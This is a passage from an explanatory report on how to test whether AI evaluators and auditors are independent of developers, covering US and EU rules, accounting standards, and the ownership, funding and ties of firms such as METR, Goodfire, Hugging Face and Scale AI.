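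The criteria will have to settle whether an auditor that uses a company's free computing is independent of that company. According to the California State Senate's *In The News* page, METR recently used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI to run an OpenAI model while it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Free credits aren't a reward for a favourable result, so they would not breach the rule on payment. But an investigator that can't afford to do its work without the company's computing may well be operationally dependent on that company. The agency would also need to decide whether credits from another developer would be any better, since that developer may be a competitor.

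Unlike the other American laws discussed here, SB 813 requires each designated organisation to report every year to the agency and the Legislature on any changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence. A checker could use those reports to spot a new investor or donor who isn't listed on an old disclosure form.

Legislators also removed a reason for developers to seek a lenient auditor. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves earlier versions of the bill. One made certification by an approved body a defence to liability, and a later one created a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit but need not accept it as conclusive, so developers gain less from a certificate that is easy to get.

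Newsom has also asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the companies building the most powerful systems and set standards for an adequate audit. The group was due to report in November 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The group's recommendations can't change either statute by themselves, but AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further professional standards for auditors.

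### The federal bill and the White House Accord

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act on 23 July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits. PolicyRisk's summary, *HR9925*, adds that the audits would be annual and that the verifiers would need a licence. According to a section-by-section summary from Trahan's office (2026), the bill would sort developers into tiers by revenue and spending, and each higher tier would have all the duties of the tiers below it.

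The House referred the bill to committee on the day of its introduction, and in September Representative Ted Lieu was still calling for a committee vote. Committees can rewrite any test of independence in the bill, so an evaluator can't yet claim to meet a federal standard. If the licensing provision survives, the licensing authority could refuse an auditor with a conflict of interest before any company hired it.

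The White House Accord's request for independent external auditors or evaluators is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. When a signatory calls its auditor "independent" under the Accord, a checker should ask which definition the company is using and compare it with one of the legal tests.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers model testing as well as compliance. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test models that pose systemic risks.

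The Code treats evaluators as independent if they don't depend on the signatory, or on its subsidiaries or associates, for money, operations or management, and if they are free from the signatory's control when they reach conclusions. It doesn't give a percentage of income at which dependence begins, so a signatory and a critic could disagree about whether an evaluator is financially dependent. California's SB 813 uses nearly the same wording but omits financial dependence from the equivalent clause.

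A signatory can also do without external evaluators if its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and still can't find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception is understandable given the shortage of evaluators, but it gives a developer some reason to set the qualifications high. A checker should look for evidence of the search, such as a public call for applicants.

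The European Commission's AI Office oversees these duties. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

### Three older tests

Auditors in other fields work under rules that leave less room for argument. The most detailed is Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to accountants who audit companies that file accounts with it. The rule begins with a general test, under which an accountant isn't independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the accountant couldn't judge impartially. This test is similar to METR's question about what a reasonable outsider would think.

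Rule 2-01 also bans specific arrangements, so that an accountant can't pass just by claiming to be reasonable. The accounting firm and the people working on the audit may not own any shares in the client, and the client may not invest in the firm. The firm may not accept contingent fees from the client or provide it with services such as bookkeeping, management or the design of financial information systems. The lead partner must hand over the audit after five years. The firm generally loses its independence if a member of the audit team takes a job overseeing the client's financial reporting without first waiting a year.

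Under the rule, a firm also isn't independent if a "close family member" of someone on the audit team, such as a parent, sibling or adult child, controls the client. The sister in Bak-Coleman's fable, who holds both founders' shares, would probably disqualify her brother.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act is shorter and easier to apply to AI. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. In the 12 months before the audit, the auditor must not have provided the platform with other services related to the matters audited, and it must commit not to provide any for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result. The limits on services and tenure also cover any legal entity connected to the platform, so a platform can't avoid them by buying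 consultancy through a sister company.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars an auditor from selling the platform services related to the audit for 12 months afterward. This is particularly useful because an auditor who hopes for a large consulting contract has a reason to please the client, even if it has never worked for that client before. Illinois and California have no equivalent rule. However, Article 37 still lets an auditor sell unrelated services to the platform, and the platform still chooses its auditor. The European Commission enforces the article and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

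The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for organisations that inspect products and installations, sorts inspection bodies into three types by how independent they are. A Type A body is independent of everyone involved. It may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects. It also may not have links to a company that does any of these things if those links could influence the result. A Type B body is a separate part of a larger organisation and inspects only for that organisation. A Type C body may also work for outsiders, and may belong to an organisation that designs or supplies the same kind of item, as long as it keeps inspection separate from that other work.

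Larkspur's own test department could be Type B, and a software company that sells AI systems while testing other people's could be Type C. Both could be accredited, because the standard doesn't reserve accreditation for independent bodies. Anyone relying on an evaluator's ISO/IEC 17020 accreditation should check both the type and the edition, since later editions may define the types differently. The ban on using the inspected item would be awkward for AI evaluators, many of whom use the models they test in their daily work, although the 2012 edition makes an exception for items that the body needs for its own operations.

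### New York City's experience

New York City has enforced an AI audit law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer may not use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

The city's rules define an independent auditor as one capable of objective and impartial judgement on everything within the audit's scope. An auditor is not independent if it was ever involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. Nor is it independent if, at any point during the audit, it has an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. These rules are clearer than the Illinois ban on some points, because they cover the vendor as well as the client and distinguish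 direct from indirect interests. But they don't mention jobs that ended before the audit or began after it.

Studies of compliance have been discouraging. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no audit report is breaking the law, because many employers may not use such tools, and employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether the law applies to them.

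The city's enforcement didn't help much. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) reports interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, who disagreed widely about what a legitimate auditor was. Some of that disagreement persisted despite the definition in the city's rules. The Illinois law should avoid the worst of the problem with scope, because computing power and revenue are easier to verify than whether a hiring tool "substantially" helps make a decision, but it could still be weakly enforced. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in the Jefferson Public Radio article that organisations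 tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law.

### Who enforces each test

| Test | Who bears the consequences of a breach | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Attorney General | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer qualifies |
| California AB 1405 | Auditor | Government Operations Agency; Board of Accountancy for accountants | 1 January 2029 |
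| California SB 813 | Designated organisation | Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Nobody yet | None while it is a bill | Not law |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer, through the AI Act | European Commission | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| SEC Rule 2-01 | Accountant and audited company | SEC | In force |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platform | European Commission | In force since 2023 for the first platforms |
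| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection body, which can lose accreditation | Accreditation bodies | Applies when a body seeks accreditation |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employer | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | July 2023 |

None of the AI laws takes the choice of auditor away from the company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both auditor bills, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want companies to "let us back in". An auditor can satisfy every rule on shares, fees and jobs and still worry about not being let back in.

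### One evaluator under two laws

Fenwick, the invented testing firm, is partly owned by a developer that competes with Larkspur, and the head of its test team recently left Larkspur. Suppose its security advice to Larkspur included designing the controls that prevent copying of Larkspur's unreleased models. Larkspur now wants Fenwick to audit its safety plan for a fixed fee.

Fenwick would probably pass the Illinois act's test. Neither company owns any part of the other, and the fee doesn't depend on the result. The rival's stake doesn't matter because the ban covers only interests between Larkspur and Fenwick. The team head's old job must appear in the report, but it doesn't disqualify her. An opponent could argue that "generally accepted auditing standards" forbid auditors from checking their own work, but Fenwick would have a fair chance of winning because the act doesn't name the standards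 it means.

Fenwick fails the independence test under AB 1405 because it designed the security controls, which an audit of the safety plan has to cover. If the team head's recent job made her responsible for the matters under audit, replacing her would resolve that conflict. Fenwick would still fail, because the ban on self-review applies to the whole firm. Larkspur would have to find another auditor or have a second firm audit the security controls.

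In other cases, the Illinois act is stricter. Its wording would bar an auditor that owned a single share in Larkspur and had no other ties, because the ban applies to holdings of any size. AB 1405 would bar that auditor only if one share could reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, which is almost certainly not the case.

A checker who isn't bound by either law should therefore apply both. Someone drafting a new rule could start with the Illinois ban on financial interests in both directions, extend it to affiliates, and add California's bans on self-review and on talks about jobs. Adding Article 37's 12-month period after the audit would cover a consulting contract that the auditor hopes to win, and adding a similar period for jobs would restore what California's legislators removed.

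## Checking ownership and control

Illinois forbids an auditor and a developer from holding financial interests in each other, but a checker can apply that ban only after finding out who owns them. Anthropic had to disclose its main shareholders before it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Most evaluators are charities or private companies with no such duty, so a checker has to work out their ownership from several records.

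Ownership and control need separate checks. Owners share in an organisation's profits and would gain from a lenient report, while whoever controls the organisation decides what it does and could order such a report. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), but they have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

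### Five things to find out, in order

A checker should begin with the legal entity behind the name, because contracts and registers use that entity's name. The evaluator's contract or the terms on its website usually give the legal name. Faculty, which belongs to Accenture, is listed in the British register as Faculty Science Limited. METR stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, according to Reuters, so a search of tax records for the initials alone may find nothing. Some small nonprofits are projects of a larger charity, known as a fiscal sponsor, rather than separate legal entities. The sponsor signs their contracts and files their tax returns, so the checker has to examine the sponsor.

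A participant's parent is easiest to find in Britain, where the public register, Companies House, names any person or company with more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, or with the right to appoint most of its board. Delaware, where many American start-ups incorporate, publishes no list of shareholders. But if the parent is a publicly traded American company, it must list its significant subsidiaries in its annual report to the SEC. A charity has no shareholders, so its parent is whoever can appoint or remove most of its board. American charities list related organisations in Schedule R of their annual tax return, Form 990. These returns are public but often more than a year out of date.

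The checker then looks for the parent's own parent, and so on up to the ultimate controller, which may be a person, a government, a charity whose board appoints itself, or a listed company with widely scattered shares. Sometimes there are two candidates. Anthropic's founders cast their 50.1% of the votes through a company called Founder LLC, but a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust's power over the board is why Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* explains. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, however, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and he reads the prospectus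 as letting them overrule the trust with the employees' support. A checker can avoid settling this by treating any organisation under Founder LLC or the trust as an affiliate of Anthropic.

The fourth check is on minority shareholders, because some of them have a board seat or a veto. Anyone can order a Delaware start-up's certificate of incorporation for a fee. It sets out the company's classes of shares, and usually shows which classes elect directors and what the company can't do without those classes' consent. Funding announcements name the main investors in each round but seldom say what percentage of the company they own. American companies that raise money privately generally file a short notice with the SEC, Form D, which names their directors. A director who first appears there just after a funding round often represents an investor.

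The last check is whether a participant is about to be sold. A listed buyer has to report a large signed deal to the SEC within days, but talks before signing leave no public record. Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal* relayed a report that OpenAI was in talks to buy Trail of Bits, a security firm that audits software and had already worked with OpenAI on a security project. Without that leak, anyone checking the firm's independence from OpenAI would have found the project but not the talks.

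### When no record gives the answer

Indirect evidence can sometimes narrow down the size of an undisclosed stake. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, Amazon did not disclose what percentage of the company it held. Fortune (2026) reported estimates in the mid-to-high teens for Amazon, based on its public filings, and about 14% for Google, based on court documents. The filing of 17 November gave 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google, so both methods came close. They work only when a stake is large enough to show up in the investor's accounts or in court documents, and a stake in a small evaluator rarely is.

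The remaining option is to ask the evaluator. The request should cover:

- every shareholder with 5% or more, and any AI company with a stake of any size
- who appoints each director, and which decisions need an investor's consent
- every offer to buy the organisation in the past year, including offers it refused

A director should sign the reply and promise to report changes. If the evaluator refuses, the checker should record its ownership as unknown. Someone writing rules can reasonably decline to count an organisation as independent until it answers, although a refusal doesn't prove it has a hidden owner, since investors often insist on confidentiality.

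### What 50% and 20% mean

A shareholder with more than half the votes normally controls a company, because they can choose its board. A majority of the shares is not always enough, since companies can issue shares that carry no votes.

A shareholder can also control a company with less than half the votes. IFRS 10, the international accounting standard on when a parent must combine another company's accounts with its own, gives the example of an investor with 48% of the votes. Thousands of others hold the rest, and none has more than 1%. The investor has control in practice because so many small holders are unlikely to organise against it. In another example, an investor with 45% doesn't have control, because two others with 26% each can outvote it if they agree with each other.

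A company's charter can separate control from share ownership altogether. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and Microsoft received about 27%. The Foundation controls OpenAI because it has the right to appoint and remove the directors, which Microsoft did not receive despite its slightly larger stake.

The accounting rules use a lower threshold, 20% of the votes, for "significant influence", which is the power to take part in a company's policy decisions without controlling them. Accountants presume that an investor with 20% or more has this influence unless the evidence clearly shows otherwise. Below 20%, they presume that the investor doesn't have it, but a seat on the board, large transactions between the two companies, an exchange of managers or the supply of essential technical information can show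 that it does.

A rival developer owns one-fifth of Fenwick, the invented testing firm. If those shares carry votes, the stake is exactly at the 20% threshold, and an accountant would start by assuming that the rival has a say in Fenwick's policies. Such influence falls short of control, so it doesn't make the two companies affiliates. But a stake below 20% doesn't make an evaluator independent, because accountants chose that figure to decide how an investor reports its profits.

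### A chain of companies

Suppose company A holds 60% of B, and B holds 60% of C, with equal votes for every share. A's economic interest in C is 60% of 60%, or 36%. If C pays out $100 in dividends, B gets $60. When B passes that on to its own shareholders, A gets $36.

A receives little more than a third of C's profits, but it controls C completely. It chooses B's board, and B's board decides how to vote B's shares in C. All three companies therefore count as one participant. If A is Larkspur and C tests Larkspur's models, C isn't an independent third party.

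A larger economic interest can come without control. Suppose A holds 40% of B, another company, D, holds the other 60%, and B owns all of C. A's economic interest in C rises from 36% to 40%, but D controls both B and C, so C belongs to D's group.

Multiplying the ownership percentages along a chain of companies shows how much an owner stands to gain, but the checker has to trace control one link at a time. If D controls both B and an AI developer, and B controls C, then C is the developer's affiliate, even though neither owns a share in the other.

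### Goodfire's investors and suitor

Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, was small. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese article relaying a report by The Information, puts it at $1 million. That was 2% of a $50 million funding round, which bought only part of the company. If Anthropic invested on the same terms as the other investors, it therefore owned less than 2% of Goodfire, even before later investors diluted its share. At the $1.25 billion valuation Goodfire announced in February 2026, a 2% stake would be worth $25 million, which is trivial for Anthropic, a company worth over a trillion dollars.

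Goodfire has a stronger tie to Anthropic through a shared investor. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures led Goodfire's 2025 round, and its stake in Anthropic had grown to more than $14 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. That is over 11 times Goodfire's value in February, so Menlo has much more to gain from Anthropic's success than Anthropic has to gain from Goodfire's. Nothing suggests that Menlo controls either company, so Goodfire and Anthropic aren't affiliates. But a checker who asked only whether OpenAI's competitors own shares in Goodfire would find Anthropic's $1 million investment and miss Menlo's stake in Anthropic.

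Goodfire may also have a reason to favor OpenAI. IT之家 reports that OpenAI approached Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026 and that one of its executives proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but they reached no deal. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company would be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, and so does its business plan, since rival developers may not want to buy from a firm that seems close to OpenAI. However, its shareholders now know that OpenAI might pay more than four times the February valuation, so anyone hoping for a second offer has a reason not to upset OpenAI. The tie to Anthropic creates the opposite bias, but there is no reason to think the two cancel out. Neither company controls Goodfire, but Goodfire should disclose its current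 shareholders, the investors on its board and any new approach from OpenAI.

### Hugging Face before and after the sale

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, agreed on 2 September 2026 to sell itself to the chipmaker Nvidia. Six weeks later, Reuters reported that Anthropic was in talks with Hugging Face about becoming an evaluator.

Hugging Face is not an Nvidia subsidiary until Nvidia's purchase of it closes, which hadn't happened as of the latest reports. Nvidia expects the sale to close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*. In late October, NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reported that the US Department of Justice was asking how the deal would affect competition.

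Even so, the sale already affects Hugging Face's incentives. Nvidia will pay Hugging Face's shareholders about $11.9 billion and has set aside up to $1 billion in shares to retain employees who join Nvidia. The people who would evaluate Anthropic's models may therefore be counting on money from Nvidia.

Nvidia is also an Anthropic shareholder. It promised in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company and bought more shares in a private sale alongside the listing. The size of its stake isn't public. Asianet Newsable notes that the prospectus names only Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, as significant shareholders and generally omits those with less than 5%, so Nvidia presumably owns less than that. At the offer price, 1% of Anthropic was worth about $11 billion, nearly as much as Nvidia is paying for Hugging Face.

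Anthropic says that its evaluators must have no stake in the company. After the sale, Hugging Face could still meet that requirement if Anthropic counted only Hugging Face's own shareholdings, but not if it counted the whole corporate group's. A checker should count the whole group's, because otherwise any investor could get around the rule by evaluating through a subsidiary. Nvidia has promised to keep the Hugging Face platform open to all model makers and to rival chips, but that promise doesn't cover evaluations.

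A short review that ends before the sale closes could go ahead if Hugging Face disclosed the deal. For a longer engagement, it is sensible to treat Hugging Face as part of Nvidia from the start. Hugging Face had turned down an offer from Nvidia about a year earlier, reportedly to stay independent, so Goodfire's refusal of OpenAI may not be final either.

### Meta's 49% of Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Scale labels training data for AI developers, evaluates their models, and publishes rankings. Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board.

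Meta's votes alone don't give it control of Scale. To call the companies affiliates, a checker would need other evidence, such as a right for Meta to appoint most of Scale's directors or a contract that lets it direct Scale's business. The case for significant influence is stronger, because accountants look for signs such as a Meta executive on Scale's board and a manager moving from one company to the other.

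Google and OpenAI reportedly began cutting ties with Scale within days of its deal with Meta. They were probably more worried about Meta learning their plans than about biased rankings. Still, their reaction suggests that Meta's lack of voting rights did little to reassure large customers.

Scale shouldn't count as an independent third party when it evaluates Meta's models, because Meta is entitled to almost half of any profits Scale distributes. When Scale evaluates models from Meta's competitors, it has the same kind of conflict as Goodfire has at OpenAI, but with far more money involved. Anyone relying on Scale's rankings should also look up its current directors, because the board may have changed since 2025.

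### Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia

The four technology companies with the best-known stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic also sell them computing power or chips. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* gives the most recent percentages for Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. Anthropic then enlarged its share offer, which will have reduced those percentages slightly. OpenAI is still unlisted and doesn't have to disclose who its shareholders are. The figure for Microsoft's stake in OpenAI dates from October 2025, and new investors have joined since.

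| Investor | Stake in OpenAI | Stake in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025, since diluted | Presumably under 5% |
| Amazon | Announced up to $50 billion in February 2026, partly conditional; percentage not public | 14.7%, without votes |
| Google | None announced | 13.7%, without votes |
| Nvidia | Announced $30 billion in February 2026; percentage not public | Presumably under 5% |

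Amazon's economic interest in Anthropic is larger than the table shows, because Amazon also holds notes that can convert into shares. Full conversion would raise its interest to 23.8%, but a cap on its ownership, which Amazon has chosen not to waive, prevents that for now. Conversion wouldn't give Amazon control, because its shares belong to a class without general voting rights.

Those shares generally become voting shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* A buyer could therefore get votes that Amazon never had, though not enough to outvote the founders. Most of Anthropic's earlier shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the listing before they can sell all their shares, and the larger ones must wait up to a year. A checker should look at the figures again during 2027.

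Amazon and Google can influence Anthropic without votes. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's sales went through their cloud services, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic also plans to spend $111 billion on computing from Google and $110 billion on computing from Amazon, according to figures that Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that relying on so few partners could lead to conflicts of interest.

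A supplier that can threaten to leave has bargaining power, perhaps a lot of it, but it doesn't control the customer, who can refuse its demands and accept the consequences.

### When a minority stake makes two companies affiliates

A minority shareholder is still an affiliate if it can direct the company. It may be able to do so because it holds the largest block of votes among thousands of small holders, because the charter lets it appoint most of the board, or because an agreement with other shareholders lets it decide how a majority of the votes are cast.

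Vetoes are harder to classify. A veto over selling the company or issuing new shares only protects the investor's money, but a veto over the annual budget or the choice of chief executive gives the investor influence over how the company is run. European merger law treats an investor with the second kind of veto as sharing control, so a checker who finds one in an evaluator's certificate of incorporation should treat the investor and the evaluator as affiliates.

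On the public evidence, none of the stakes in the table meets these tests. Some critics of the industry would like a stricter rule, because deals such as Meta's with Scale can create close ties without meeting the tests. But if any shared investor made two companies affiliates, OpenAI and Anthropic would be affiliates through Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, even though they compete fiercely, and much of the industry would count as one group. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, cites the British competition authority's count of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

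Control is the better test of which participants belong to the same group, and smaller stakes are better treated as conflicts of interest. Suppose Amazon, Google, Anthropic, Accenture and Faculty all sign a joint statement on a new Anthropic model. Accenture controls Faculty, so the five signatories make up four groups. Amazon and Google are separate from Anthropic, but neither is an independent third party on an Anthropic model, because each has a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion.

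## Checking who pays and who chooses the evaluator

An evaluator that no AI company owns may still depend on one for money. Anthropic owns neither METR nor Accenture. METR charges nothing and gets most of its money from donations, but Accenture charges for its work and also helps other businesses use Anthropic's models. Anthropic chose both of them, so a checker has to find out who picks an evaluator as well as who pays it.

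### Forms of payment

Fees are the easiest payment to find, because a contract has to state them. Developers also give evaluators free use of their models, usually as credits for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. METR uses free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens for testing the developer's own model provide access that the evaluator needs for the test, but tokens that help to write the evaluator's software save it money, and the developer can end that saving by withdrawing the credits.

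A checker can estimate the value of free credits and count it as income. For example, MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists its access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro and Codex on its *Financial Transparency* page as a non-cash donation worth an estimated $120,000. Many charities don't publish such a figure, and free credits may not appear on Form 990 because the form leaves donated services out of total revenue.

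A grant can come with the prospect of more work. The Stack described an Anthropic scheme that offered money to people who build evaluations. Successful applicants would run a pilot for a few weeks, and Anthropic would then either expand the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished product. A tester in such a pilot has been paid little so far but could lose a lot of future business, and its accounts for the year wouldn't show that risk.

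Other commercial business is the hardest to identify, because the money may come from someone other than the developer. For example, a bank may pay a consulting firm to install a developer's model, but the firm needs the developer's goodwill to keep selling that service. A checker should therefore ask for all payments from the developer and its affiliates over the past three years, all income from selling or installing the developer's products, and every open bid or letter of intent.

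### Calculating dependence on one payer

The dependence ratio is the share of an evaluator's total income in a given year that comes from one payer's corporate group. Income here includes credits and other gifts in kind.

Fenwick, the invented testing firm, earns 5% of its income from evaluating Larkspur's models and 15% from advising Larkspur on security. Suppose its cash income is $10 million, including a $400,000 grant from a Larkspur subsidiary. Larkspur also gives it credits worth $600,000.

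| What the checker counts | From Larkspur's group | Fenwick's total income | Dependence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation fees only | $0.5 million | $10 million | 5% |
| Adding security advice | $2 million | $10 million | 20% |
| Adding the subsidiary's grant | $2.4 million | $10 million | 24% |
| Adding credits | $3 million | $10.6 million | 28% |

Fenwick could truthfully tell a journalist that evaluating Larkspur brings in only 5% of its income, but the share that matters for judging its independence is more than five times as high.

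The International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants limits how much an audit firm can depend on one client for fees without taking action. The current rules apply to accounting periods starting on or after 15 December 2022. The stricter threshold applies to "public interest entities", which include listed companies and banks. If such a client provides more than 15% of the firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must consider whether a review by an outside accountant, before it issues its audit opinion, would deal with the threat to its independence. It must also make sure the public learns of the dependence. After five years above 15%, it normally has to give up the audit. For other clients, the threshold is 30% for five years running, and the firm may keep the client if an outside review is enough of a safeguard.

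At 28%, Fenwick would exceed the 15% limit for a public interest entity but not the limit for an ordinary client. The code applies these percentages to audits of accounts and sets no figure for most other kinds of assurance, so they don't bind an AI evaluator. The 15% limit is still the sensible one to borrow, because it exists for cases where many outsiders rely on the auditor's opinion, and many outsiders also rely on a published evaluation of a widely used model.

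A low ratio can be misleading when all the clients want the same thing. If seven developers each supplied 14.3% of an evaluator's income, each would pass. But the evaluator would depend entirely on AI developers, and it could lose several of them at once if it gained a reputation for harshness. A checker should also calculate the share of income that comes from all AI developers combined.

Large grants also distort the calculation. Epoch AI's *Funders* page records $22.7 million from one charity, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026, after about $3.3 million from the same source earlier that year. If a grant of that size had to last three years, it would provide about $7.6 million a year. Counting it all in 2026 would overstate the dependence that year and understate it in the next two, so it is better to spread a grant over the period it covers.

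### METR's income

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office.

METR lists many of its supporters, including the UK government's AI Security Institute and several foundations, such as Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. It also lists individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. METR's first institutional-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that the conference organiser TED brings together. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) put METR's share at about $17 million of the $38 million for a joint project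 with the research organisation RAND. METR's total contributions for 2024 were less than $17 million, so it can't have counted the whole share as income that year.

METR's list of supporters doesn't give amounts, so an outsider can't work out how much METR depends on any of them. The pooled funds add another difficulty, because their donors' money reaches METR indirectly.

METR receives no cash from AI developers, but it does receive in-kind support. OpenAI provided credits worth about $400,000 for the Hugging Face investigation, equal to about 3% of METR's contributions in 2024. That share would be smaller now if METR's income has grown, as it probably has, but METR also receives tokens from other developers and publishes no total. Even a generous estimate of all in-kind support would probably be under 15%. The bigger concern is that when METR needs to investigate an OpenAI model, it can't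 buy access from anyone else.

METR now refuses donations from developers' employees, but its founder, Beth Barnes, once described a policy that allowed some of them as long as they made up less than half of METR's funding. A checker should therefore ask for the dates and amounts of any that METR accepted. Barnes also said that METR needs so much money because it has to compete for staff with the companies it assesses.

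### Donors who own shares in Anthropic

Critics of METR, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, point to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That doesn't rule out money from investors who don't work at the companies.

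Some of the investors are publicly known. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also took part. Anthropic named Jane Street among the investors in its September 2025 round.

Three of these investors have a link to METR's list of supporters. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly advises Tallinn on his giving. The list also includes Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt founded with his wife, Wendy, and current or former employees of Jane Street, which invested in Anthropic. Those employees may not own any shares themselves. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money that the charity Coefficient Giving distributes. It isn't on METR's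 list, but the list is incomplete, and Coefficient Giving is a major funder of other organisations in the field, including Epoch AI.

The critics are right that some of METR's money comes from sources linked to Anthropic investors. They have not shown how much, whether each investor still held shares at the time of the gift, or whether any donor tried to influence a report. Bak-Coleman's complaint that donors' stakes go undisclosed is fair, because a reader of METR's reports would have to piece these links together from METR's own list and several other records.

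A donor's stake in an AI company can matter even when the donation is small. Someone with $1 billion of Anthropic shares gains $10 million if the price rises by 1%, which could easily exceed what that person gives to an evaluator. But the donor must also be able to influence the report. After making a gift, a donor can only decline to give again, and METR could replace one lost donor more easily than a testing firm could replace its main client.

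METR's recent work offers some evidence on whether its donors make it lenient. In November 2026, it concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" in the company's AI development, KSL reported. The criticism came at an awkward time for Anthropic, which was due to list its shares later that month. However, METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which might please investors even though it alarms people who worry about safety. These findings are therefore good evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic, but weaker evidence that it will publish something that hurts Anthropic's shareholders.

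METR could settle much of this by publishing how much each major donor gave and asking those donors to declare any holdings in AI companies. Counting only donors who give at least 5% of METR's annual income as major would keep the work manageable. For pooled funds, METR could ask the managers to request the same declaration from their largest donors.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies. One alternative is established businesses that already evaluate AI systems for clients, such as the defence contractor Booz Allen. These businesses don't rely on donors, but they have a reason to please their customers.

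### Accenture's business with Anthropic

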